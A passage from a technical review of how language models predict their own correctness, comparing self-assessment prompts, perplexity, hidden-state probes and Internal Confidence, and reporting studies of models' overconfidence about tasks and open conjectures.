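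Chen and colleagues used their validation data to test how the number of examples affects the AUROC of Internal Confidence. They randomly chose one to five pairs, each with one query the model could answer and one it couldn't. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were fairly stable and rose slightly with more pairs. The score for Phi-3-mini fluctuated, especially on trivia.

Phi-3-mini, whose results depended most on the examples, was also the only model for which Chen and colleagues used examples in their main experiments. They reasoned that smaller models benefit from demonstrations. The experiment doesn't test the effect of label balance, because each set of pairs had equal numbers of both labels, and it didn't vary the order separately. A fairer evaluation would repeat the test with the same examples in different orders, then with different proportions of "yes", and report how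 much the results vary.

### Before the answer exists

A model has more information to draw on when it is asked how sure it is after answering a question than when it is asked beforehand. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. The experiments mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence.

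One study used activation steering to test whether the model works out its confidence when it reaches the request for a confidence rating or has already done so by the end of the answer. Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state at one position. The vector points from typical low-confidence hidden states to high-confidence ones, or the other way round. If changing the hidden state at a position changes the rating, that position carries information about confidence that the model uses.

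Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also worked, but its effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when it gives the rating.

In a second experiment that supports this account, Kumaran and colleagues copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. This lowered the confidence rating, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence trials did not lower it. By blocking attention to particular tokens, they also found that the model did not recompute confidence from the question and answer at the final colon.

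Steering just before the answer or at its first token had no effect on the rating. The model makes the stored evaluation from its answer, so it can't use that evaluation when asked beforehand whether it can answer. It has to judge the query in some other way, which this experiment did not examine.

Despite that result, the hidden states before an answer might still indicate whether the model is likely to be right. The answer was already fixed in the prompt, so steering before it could not change what the model had to evaluate. Researchers can use a probe to test whether those hidden states predict correctness, even if the model does not use them when it later rates the answer.

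Having an answer to evaluate doesn't always help either. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the coding agents started, when the estimating model could read the software but not run or change it. These early estimates had slightly higher AUROCs than ordinary reviews of the finished code:

| Model | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62% | 58% |
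| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 55% |

With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. But one example shows how seeing finished work can make a model overconfident. Before trying to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the code needed an exact name that it might not have learned. After seeing plausible code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

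### Reasoning before the reply

The distinction between asking before and after the model answers is less clear for reasoning models, which can write a long private chain of thought before a one-word reply. If the model solves the problem in that chain of thought before replying "yes", the reply may be more accurate, but asking first saves little computation.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how P(Yes) changes over the course of a solution. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out solutions to maths problems. It was then given increasingly long portions of each solution and asked after each portion whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the portions grew, P(Yes) moved towards 1 for problems where the model's final self-assessment was "Yes" and towards 0 for those where it was "No".

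The AUROC also rose, but it measured how well P(Yes) predicted the model's final "Yes" or "No" rather than the correctness of the solution. The result therefore shows the model settling on a verdict, but not that the verdict became more accurate.

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for tasks that a model could complete in its chain of thought, to keep it from trying them before judging whether it could do them. This is possible only when the developer allows it. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists no setting for switching reasoning off, so a user who asks Astra whether it can answer a question can't easily rule out that it has already tried.

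### Self-prediction by recent models

Tests of newer models mostly use programming tasks, where software can check the results. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 50%, so their estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed.

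Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and also seemed to have higher AUROCs. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, reasoning models such as o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were no better at predicting their own success than non-reasoning models, and some were worse.

Three studies from 2026 give exact figures. Kaddour and colleagues' estimates come from a copy of the model that could read the software. Suvarna and colleagues gave the models only the description of each task in TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, two sets of command-line tasks. Their models included Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on such tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. For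 the first two studies, each predicted rate below is the actual rate plus the reported gap.

| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% | 37 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 points |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
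| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 51 points |

All the models were overconfident, but the gap between predicted and actual success depended heavily on task difficulty. On TBLite, the three predictions were within 9 points of one another, while actual success differed by 31 points. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the small models largely because it solved more tasks, rather than because it made lower predictions. Similarly, the extra training behind Tmax-9B raised success on TBLite by 13 points but lowered the prediction by only about 3.

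The same pattern appears between the two benchmarks. All three models predicted lower success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder, but their actual success fell further. A model can therefore seem well calibrated only because it has become good at the benchmark, and it will be overconfident again on a harder one.

The conjectures are an extreme case. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or had faulty statements. Over about three weeks, the model solved 9 of the remaining 87. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), was 0.351. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25.

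The gap would probably have been smaller if someone other than the model had picked the conjectures. If estimates contain random errors, a list of problems with high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high by chance. The labels are more trustworthy than in most studies because the researchers checked the solutions in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, though some of those proofs take certain geometric facts as given.

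GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances were far too high, but they ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 71.4%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance (23.5%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few attempts would have done better to start with the problems it rated highest. These figures are based on only nine successes, so they could easily have come out differently.

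The newest models can also be too pessimistic when they predict how long a task will take them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents for such forecasts in *AgentTime*. In the main experiments, which used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, the forecasts were mostly too long. This suggests that models' overconfidence about success does not come from a general optimism, though the researchers did not ask for a chance of success in these forecasts.

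Models have therefore become less overconfident in some cases, but not in general. The best evidence of a decline is the Claude trend, which comes from one set of short tasks with reasoning switched off. On harder work, leading models of late 2025 and 2026 still overestimated their success by 13 to 77 points. None of these studies repeats Ji and colleagues' test on a current model, so it is unclear whether a current model would still output "yes" for nearly all of the same queries.

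Labelled examples can correct a model's overconfidence without improving how well its estimates rank successes above failures. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates from reviews of finished code to match the actual results, the expected calibration error fell from 42% to 1%, but the AUROC stayed at 58%. Gemini 3 Pro's early estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

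## Predicting correctness from hidden states

A model's hidden states contain much more information than its yes-or-no reply to a self-assessment prompt. Llama 2 7B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at every layer, and a pattern in them may indicate a wrong answer even when the model would reply "yes". A probe learns such patterns from questions the model has already answered, using grades for those answers. Internal Confidence needs no graded answers because it uses P(Yes), computed at many points in the network.

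### P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict which questions they could answer. They worked at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters and added a small output layer, called a head, to each one. The head gives P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. In its simplest form, such a head computes

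$$P(\text{IK}) = \sigma\left(v \cdot h_N + b\right)$$

where h<sub>N</sub> is the hidden state of the question's last token, v and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability.

The correct value of P(IK) is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. If 18 of 30 samples are right, the value is 0.6. This measure is finer-grained than a yes-or-no label based on one greedy answer.

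A P(IK) predictor trained only on trivia partly predicted which maths, coding and story-completion problems the model would solve, though its probabilities were poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem, although the training questions included neither. A system could therefore compute P(IK) before and after a search to check whether the documents had helped.

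Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the language model for this task. Later probing methods train only a separate classifier and keep the model's weights unchanged, so the model answers questions exactly as before.

### A gated network

Ji and colleagues take the hidden state of the query's last token at a chosen layer, x, and pass it through a small network:

$$H = W_{\text{down}}\left(W_{\text{up}}\,x \times \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

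The calculation has four steps:

1. The "up" matrix turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 11,008 new ones.
2. The "gate" matrix turns the same 4,096 numbers into another 11,008, and SiLU shrinks the negative ones towards zero.
3. The network multiplies the two lists together, number by number.
4. The "down" matrix combines the 11,008 products into a prediction, "hallucinated" or "faithful".

The gate lets one feature count only when another is present. Suppose an "up" value is 2. If its gate value is 3, SiLU gives 2.86 and the product is 5.7. If the gate value is −3, SiLU gives −0.14 and the product is −0.28. The network could use this to learn that a rare name matters in a question about dates but not in a request to translate a sentence.

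Ji and colleagues copied this design, including its dimensions, from the blocks inside Llama 2. The first two matrices together have about 90 million weights, a little over 1% of the number in Llama 2 7B. Training took ten passes through the data on a single graphics processor.

They also tried a plain network without the gate:

| Task | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
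| Dialogue | 74.22% | 71.12% |
| Question answering | 82.55% | 81.84% |
| Summarisation | 88.95% | 87.59% |
| Translation | 76.90% | 74.90% |

The gate added 0.7 to 3.1 points, so the plain network could already use most of the information. The comparison did not include a linear probe, which would have shown whether the task needs a network at all.

### The difference between two averages

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest linear probe there is. They ran six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on a set of questions, saved the hidden state of each question's last token, and graded the answers. They then averaged the hidden states for the correctly answered questions, did the same for the incorrectly answered ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

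$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result is a direction that points from typical failures to typical successes. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}}\right)$$

Suppose the hidden states have only two dimensions and the model has answered four questions:

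| Question | Hidden state | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 6) | Correct | 2.3 |
| B | (6, 4) | Correct | 2.7 |
| C | (0, 3) | Incorrect | −2.7 |
| D | (2, 1) | Incorrect | −2.3 |
| New question | (6, 3) | Not yet given | 2.1 |

The correct answers average (5, 5) and the incorrect ones (1, 2), so w is (4, 3), with length 5. The midpoint is (3, 3.5). The new question lies (3, −0.5) from the midpoint. Its score is (3 × 4 − 0.5 × 3) / 5 = 2.1, so the probe predicts a correct answer. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

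This method does not account for how much each dimension varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the second dimension in the example also increased with question length, long questions would get higher scores regardless of what the model knew. The distance measure that Ren and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar text corrects for such variation by including the covariance. With few examples, however, the covariance is hard to estimate accurately, and the difference of averages has the advantage of not needing it.

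The score is also not a probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make this objection to similar probes that classify statements as true or false. A middling score could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate the cases. They also object that a single axis forces every statement to be true or false, even when the model knows nothing about it. In their tests on 16 open models, common probes failed to find a reliable direction for truth and sometimes did worse than a zero-shot prompt.

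Another of their criticisms is that probes for true and false statements usually learn from labels that describe the world, which may not match what the model has stored. This applies less to questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded each model's own answers and used the grades as labels, so the labels do describe the model. But "incorrect" covers both a model that has never encountered a fact and one that has learned it wrongly.

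Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a specific format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as incorrect. These questions had consistently lower scores than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong, so the direction seems to track something like confidence. On questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. It also had a high score for A. A. Milne, but the birth year it gave was ten years too late.

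### Probes with other targets

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted how much a model knows about a person, place or thing before anyone asks a particular question. Their probe, KEEN, reads the hidden state of the last token of a name in the phrase "This document describes [name]". It averages the states from three consecutive layers about three-quarters of the way up, which would be layers 23 to 25 in a model with 32. It then predicts the share of questions about that name that the model will answer correctly:

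$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here z is the averaged state, with each dimension scaled to run from 0 to 1, and θ is a list of learned weights. Pythia 12B's correct value for George Washington was 0.67, because the model answered 8 of 12 questions correctly.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 names with about five questions each, and tested the probe on names it had not trained on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy across six models, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation for the number of views of each name's Wikipedia page was only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views are a weak baseline, though, because a few famous names have enormous counts, which lowers a linear correlation. In a second task, predicting the share of true claims in a biography written by Vicuna 13B, a logarithmic version of page views had a correlation of 0.65, compared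 with 0.66 for the probe. The probe's advantage was larger for the other models and tasks.

A probe that gives each name a single score can't distinguish between questions about the same name. A model may correctly answer a question about Napoleon's birthplace but get one about his mathematics teacher wrong. It is better suited to finding gaps in a model's knowledge, which developers could fill with further training, than to screening individual questions.

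Another target is how much the model's answers would vary. Semantic entropy measures this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c, in the simplest version. Suppose a model answers the question about France ten times in ten different wordings, eight of which mean Paris and two Lyon. Treating every wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 2.30. Grouping them by meaning gives 0.50, which better reflects how little the model is wavering.

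Sampling makes this measure slow. Chen and colleagues found that it took 133 to 152 seconds per question with Qwen2.5 14B. A Bayesian estimator described in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer sampled answers on average for the same performance.

The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) need sampled answers only during training. Each probe is a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) that predicts from a hidden state whether semantic entropy will be high or low. In one set of experiments, the probes used the hidden state just before the first token of the answer, which makes them a query-level measure.

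Training a semantic entropy probe involves comparing the model's answers with one another, so developers can train it on real users' questions without reference answers. But a model that always repeats the same misconception has a semantic entropy of zero, and a perfect probe would rate it as certain.

### Internal Confidence

Chen and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question, and they calculate P(Yes) from the hidden state of every token at every layer, as if each layer were the last. Internal Confidence is a weighted average of the results:

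$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_n\,w_l\;P\big(\text{Yes} \mid h_n^{(l)}\big)$$

The weights are largest at the last token and the last layer and fall away quickly from there. For position j in a sequence of J tokens or layers, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha (J-j)^2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} e^{-\alpha (J-k)^2}}$$

A larger α concentrates the average more tightly around the end. With α = 1, the value used in the main experiments, each P(Yes) contributes this much:

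| | Last token | One token earlier | Two tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 52.0% | 19.1% | 1.0% |
| One layer lower | 19.1% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Two layers lower | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The last two tokens at the last two layers account for 97% of the Internal Confidence score. The measure is therefore much more local than its description suggests, and nearly everything it adds to ordinary P(Yes) must come from the three positions next to the last token and layer. If P(Yes) is 0.9 at the last token and layer, 0.6 one token earlier, 0.7 one layer lower and 0.4 at the remaining position, Internal Confidence is about 0.76, because P(Yes) is lower at the other three positions.

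A P(Yes) of 0.8 halfway up the network may mean little. The model uses the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores only at the last layer, so training does little to make that matrix work on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found that average P(Yes) on maths problems generally rose from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later tokens.

They also varied α on validation data. Phi-3-mini improved steadily as the weights became more concentrated, Qwen2.5 14B improved up to a point, and Llama 3.1 8B changed little. No value was best for every model and dataset, and they kept α = 1 as a reasonable default.

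### Labels and running time

The methods differ most in what someone has to supply before using them:

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gated network | Queries with graded answers | About 90 million weights |
| Difference of averages | Queries with graded answers | Two average hidden states |
| KEEN | Several graded questions for each name | One weight per dimension |
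| Semantic entropy probe | Queries with several sampled answers | One weight per dimension and a constant |
| Internal Confidence | Nothing | Nothing |

That last row has small exceptions for Internal Confidence. Phi-3-mini's prompt included two examples, and on TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose where to centre the weights. Setting a threshold also requires some labelled queries, as it does for perplexity.

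The difference of averages needs few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained it on random samples of trivia questions, varying the sample size and repeating each size ten times. It was useful with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full training set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. Predicting correctness on simple arithmetic problems took the most training data, perhaps because arithmetic errors have little in common with one another.

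Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models represent correctness along a straight line in the space of hidden states. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because two averages stabilize quickly whether or not a more flexible probe would do better. The result shows that the direction is stable but gives little information about what a linear probe misses. The direct test is to train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same hidden states. Neither group's comparison did this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' non-linear comparison used text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, and Ji and colleagues compared two non-linear networks.

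Collecting the labels takes far more computation than fitting the probe. Calculating the averages from 10,000 saved hidden states took less than three minutes on a CPU, while running the six models took about 160 hours on GPUs. In Ji and colleagues' study, grading with QuestEval alone took 10.25 seconds per response. At that rate, 160 responses would take under half an hour to grade, and 2,560 would take more than seven hours.

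Once trained, the gated network took 0.05 seconds per query, against 1.36 seconds for the likelihood baseline. The gap is oddly large, because query perplexity and hidden states both come from a single pass of the query through the model, followed by a little arithmetic for perplexity or a small network for the hidden states. The likelihood baseline may have used more than one pass, or the 0.05 seconds may leave out the pass through Llama 2. Ji and colleagues don't break down the timings, so the figures don't establish that a probe is inherently 27 times faster than perplexity.

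A probe's more certain advantage is speed when the model goes on to answer. It can read the hidden states that the model computes for the question anyway, so the estimate adds almost no running time. Internal Confidence uses a separate prompt that asks whether the model can answer, so the model has to process the question once for the estimate and again for the answer. This adds a fraction of a second, which could be noticeable before a one-word answer but matters little before a long one.

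### Which layer to read

Ji and colleagues found that prediction was poor from early layers, better from middle layers and best from the deepest layers. They suggest that the early layers mostly capture basic grammar and the later ones more abstract patterns.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the early layers did poorly, but performance levelled off around the middle of the network. They tested every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones, numbering the layers from 0:

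| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for trivia | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 95% |

For some models, the choice of layer hardly matters, even though these positions look very different. In a second comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's best layer for trivia was 16 instead of 14, with an AUROC of 80.3% against 80.2%. When AUROC varies this little between layers, which one ranks first is due to chance.

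The choice of layer matters more when the type of question changes. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 was best on trivia and gave an AUROC of 83.5% on simple arithmetic. Layer 32 was best on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 97.9%. It was also best on the longer word problems in GSM8K, but the AUROC there was only 62.5%.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best position for reading P(Yes) depends on the task. On trivia and science questions, P(Yes) was most informative near the last layer and last token, so they centre the weights there. On maths problems, the best position was lower in the network. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the best layer was 9 for Phi-3-mini, 7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 23 for Qwen2.5 14B. This may be because popular falsehoods raise P(Yes) in the last layers, but nobody has tested this explanation.

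All three results agree that the earliest layers are poor for ordinary factual questions. Above the middle, the best layer depends on the task, the model and the method. P(Yes) relies on a matrix designed for the last layer, which should favour late layers, while a probe is trained on whichever layer it uses. Ji and colleagues also tested translation and other tasks with long outputs, where the relevant information may form in later layers than it does for a fact about a named person. Anyone fitting a probe to a new model would do best to try several layers from the middle upwards on labelled validation data, and to repeat the search if the kind of query changes.

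### Known and unknown names

A probe can predict correctness without showing what signal it detects or whether the model uses that signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a more specific signal of whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

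$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\,d_i \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each d is a fixed direction, a is how strongly that direction is active for this token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and researchers then check which inputs activate each one.

Ferrando and colleagues found some directions in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B that were mostly active on names the model could recall facts about, and others mostly active on names it could not, such as those of unfamiliar athletes or films.

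They then tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the chat model's hidden states, which could make it refuse questions or hallucinate answers. Kumaran and colleagues later used this technique, called steering, on confidence ratings. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have used an existing recognition mechanism to decide when to refuse. The directions also disrupted later attention heads, the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer.

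This is causal evidence, which the probes for correctness lack. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that "I don't know" replies had low scores, but they didn't change the hidden states to test whether a lower score produces such replies. Ji and colleagues also didn't intervene on the eight last-layer dimensions they found most informative about hallucination. In both cases, the model might not use the pattern the probe found.

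However, the steering result concerns whether a model answers, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. Every chat model recognises Shakespeare's name, so a feature for known names should be active in the question about his tenth birthday. That would push the model towards answering when it should decline.

Ferrando and colleagues came closer to predicting correctness in a second experiment. They left out the questions the chat model refused and looked for the direction whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect answers. This direction predicted errors well, but they tested it only on the Gemma models.

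Gottesman and Geva changed the model's knowledge instead of its hidden states, by training Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about particular subjects. When they applied KEEN again, its scores rose for those subjects and tended to fall for others. The names had not changed, so the probe was responding to something the model had learned. That could still have been greater familiarity with the names, since training on an article about a subject increases both familiarity and knowledge.

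## The measures compared on the same queries

A fair ranking of perplexity, self-assessment prompts and hidden-state methods requires testing them all with the same model, queries and labels, and two studies come close to this. Ji and colleagues compared perplexity and both prompts with a classifier trained on hidden states, using accuracy as the score. Chen and colleagues used AUROC to compare perplexity and P(Yes) with Internal Confidence, another hidden-state method. The hidden-state method scored higher in both studies, but in some comparisons its lead was much smaller than in the headline figures.

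### Fifteen kinds of task

Ji and colleagues had Llama 2 7B respond, without any retrieved documents, to queries from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. The queries covered 15 kinds of task and more than 700 datasets. The hidden-state classifier averaged 84.32% accuracy. Perplexity came second, with results that varied widely between tasks, and the two self-assessment prompts came last.

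Most of the baseline results appear only in a chart. These are the ones that Ji and colleagues state as numbers, along with the classifier's results on five tasks:

| Method | Task | Accuracy | Reported F1 | F1 of a constant predictor with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Number conversion | 96.00% | 94.04% | 94.04% |
| Hidden states | Summarisation | 88.95% | 88.08% | 83.75% |
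| Hidden states | Question answering | 82.55% | 82.37% | 74.66% |
| Hidden states | Translation | 76.90% | 76.90% | 66.86% |
| Hidden states | Dialogue | 74.22% | 74.33% | 63.24% |
| Perplexity | Data-to-text | 92.08% | 88.28% | 88.28% |
| Perplexity | Translation | 50.36% | 33.73% | 33.73% |

The values in the last column are calculated from the published figures as 2p²/(1+p), where p is the accuracy, on the assumption that Ji and colleagues used support-weighted F1. They do not report these values themselves.

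Three rows match to two decimals, including the tasks where perplexity did best and worst. In those cases the method almost certainly gave every query the same label. Coincidence is unlikely because F1 is very sensitive to even a few predictions of the other label. In a test set of 1,000 data-to-text queries, predicting the rarer label once correctly and once incorrectly would leave accuracy unchanged but raise F1 by about 0.2 points.

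The matches also support the assumption about averaging, because two other ways of computing F1 would not produce them. A constant predictor would score 66.99% on translation and 95.88% on data-to-text if the F1 covered only the predicted class, and 33.49% and 47.94% if it were an unweighted average of the two classes.

Perplexity therefore scored 92.08% on data-to-text because 92.08% of those queries had the same label, so the score doesn't show whether perplexity can tell easy queries from hard ones. The classifier's 96.00% on number conversion has the same explanation. The common label there must be "faithful", since number conversion had the lowest hallucination rate of the 15 tasks and translation's rate was about 50%. A prompt to which Llama 2 nearly always replied "yes" should also have scored about 96% on number conversion.

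The classifier looks best on translation. The two labels were almost equally common, so a constant predictor could reach only 50.36%, and the classifier beat that by 26.5 points. Its results on summarisation, question answering and dialogue also don't fit the formula for a constant predictor, so it predicted both labels on those tasks.

On translation, the perplexity threshold put every test query on the same side, so it was more likely fitted on all 15 tasks pooled together than on translation alone. When the labels are evenly split, a threshold fitted only on translation queries would usually fall somewhere in the middle of their perplexities, even if perplexity were useless, because chance patterns in the training data would favour some point there. Ji and colleagues refer to a single optimal threshold for their training data, which fits this reading, but they don't say explicitly that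 they pooled the tasks. If they did, perplexity might have worked better with a separate threshold for each task.

### The missing baseline for the average

The text of the paper doesn't say how accurate a constant predictor would be on each task. Without that baseline, the average of 84.32% is hard to interpret. The matches supply the baseline for three tasks: 50.36% for translation, 92.08% for data-to-text and 96.00% for number conversion. In the other twelve it is at least 50%, because the commoner of two labels always covers at least half the queries. If the average gives each task equal weight, the baseline is therefore at least

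$$\frac{50.36 + 92.08 + 96.00 + 12 \times 50}{15} = 55.9\%$$

The classifier's average lead over a constant predictor is then at most 28.4 points, and it could be much smaller. If the more common label covered 75% of the queries on average in the other twelve tasks, the constant predictor's average accuracy would be 75.9% and the lead would be 8.4 points.

The 84.32% average also weights each category equally, although translation had 394 datasets, question answering 207, and number conversion only two. An average over datasets would be somewhat lower, because the classifier scored below 84.32% on both translation and question answering.

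Accuracy and F1 also don't measure how well the classifier ranks queries. Ji and colleagues retrained it to predict each grader's score directly, and its errors were largest when the target was a response's rank among the others. This isn't strong evidence of poor ranking, because ranks are spread evenly over their range, whereas raw scores often bunch together, which makes them easier to predict with a small error.

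### Internal Confidence against the baselines

Chen and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem of lopsided labels by using AUROC. These are the averages over trivia, science and maths questions:

| Model | Query perplexity | Summed surprisal | P(Yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 64.2% |
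| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.7% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 67.1% |

Internal Confidence does not outperform P(Yes) on the smallest model but clearly does on the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that its advantage grows with model size, but the three models come from three different developers, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

P(Yes) outperformed perplexity on two of the three models, whereas both of Ji and colleagues' prompts did worse than perplexity. This difference is probably due in part to the threshold that Ji and colleagues fitted for perplexity. When both measures are used to rank queries without a threshold, neither is consistently better.

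The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table shows how many points of AUROC Internal Confidence gained or lost relative to P(Yes):

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.3 | −0.3 | +13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 |

Llama's gains from Internal Confidence are surprisingly large, given that the measure puts more than half its weight on the position P(Yes) uses. On trivia, Llama's AUROC was 55.4% with P(Yes), 65.9% with a plain average over all layers and tokens, and 68.7% with Internal Confidence. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer relying on the last position alone, and the weighting added 2.8 points.

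On maths, Internal Confidence's gains over P(Yes) are less impressive because summed surprisal did about as well or better. Summed surprisal scored 9.7 points higher than Internal Confidence for Phi-3-mini, 0.4 points higher for Llama and 0.4 points lower for Qwen. Since summed surprisal may mostly reflect the length of the problem, the maths results don't establish that Internal Confidence detects anything beyond length.

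Measured by average expected calibration error, Internal Confidence was better calibrated than P(Yes) for Llama (15.1% against 22.4%) and Qwen (16.8% against 20.3%), but worse calibrated for Phi-3-mini (12.7% against 7.5%).

### Harder questions

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more difficult datasets: SimpleQA, MuSiQue and TruthfulQA, the one built around common misconceptions.

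| Dataset | Model | Query perplexity | P(Yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Phi-3-mini | 52.4% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.1% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| MuSiQue | Phi-3-mini | 55.2% | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen2.5 14B | 53.7% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-3-mini | 54.1% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
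| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 43.3% | 63.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 14B | 52.6% | 42.6% | 58.0% |

Internal Confidence leads P(Yes) by an average of 5.2 to 7.3 points across the three datasets. Nearly all of that lead comes from TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA and MuSiQue together, the average lead is zero for Phi-3-mini, 1.1 points for Llama and 0.15 points for Qwen.

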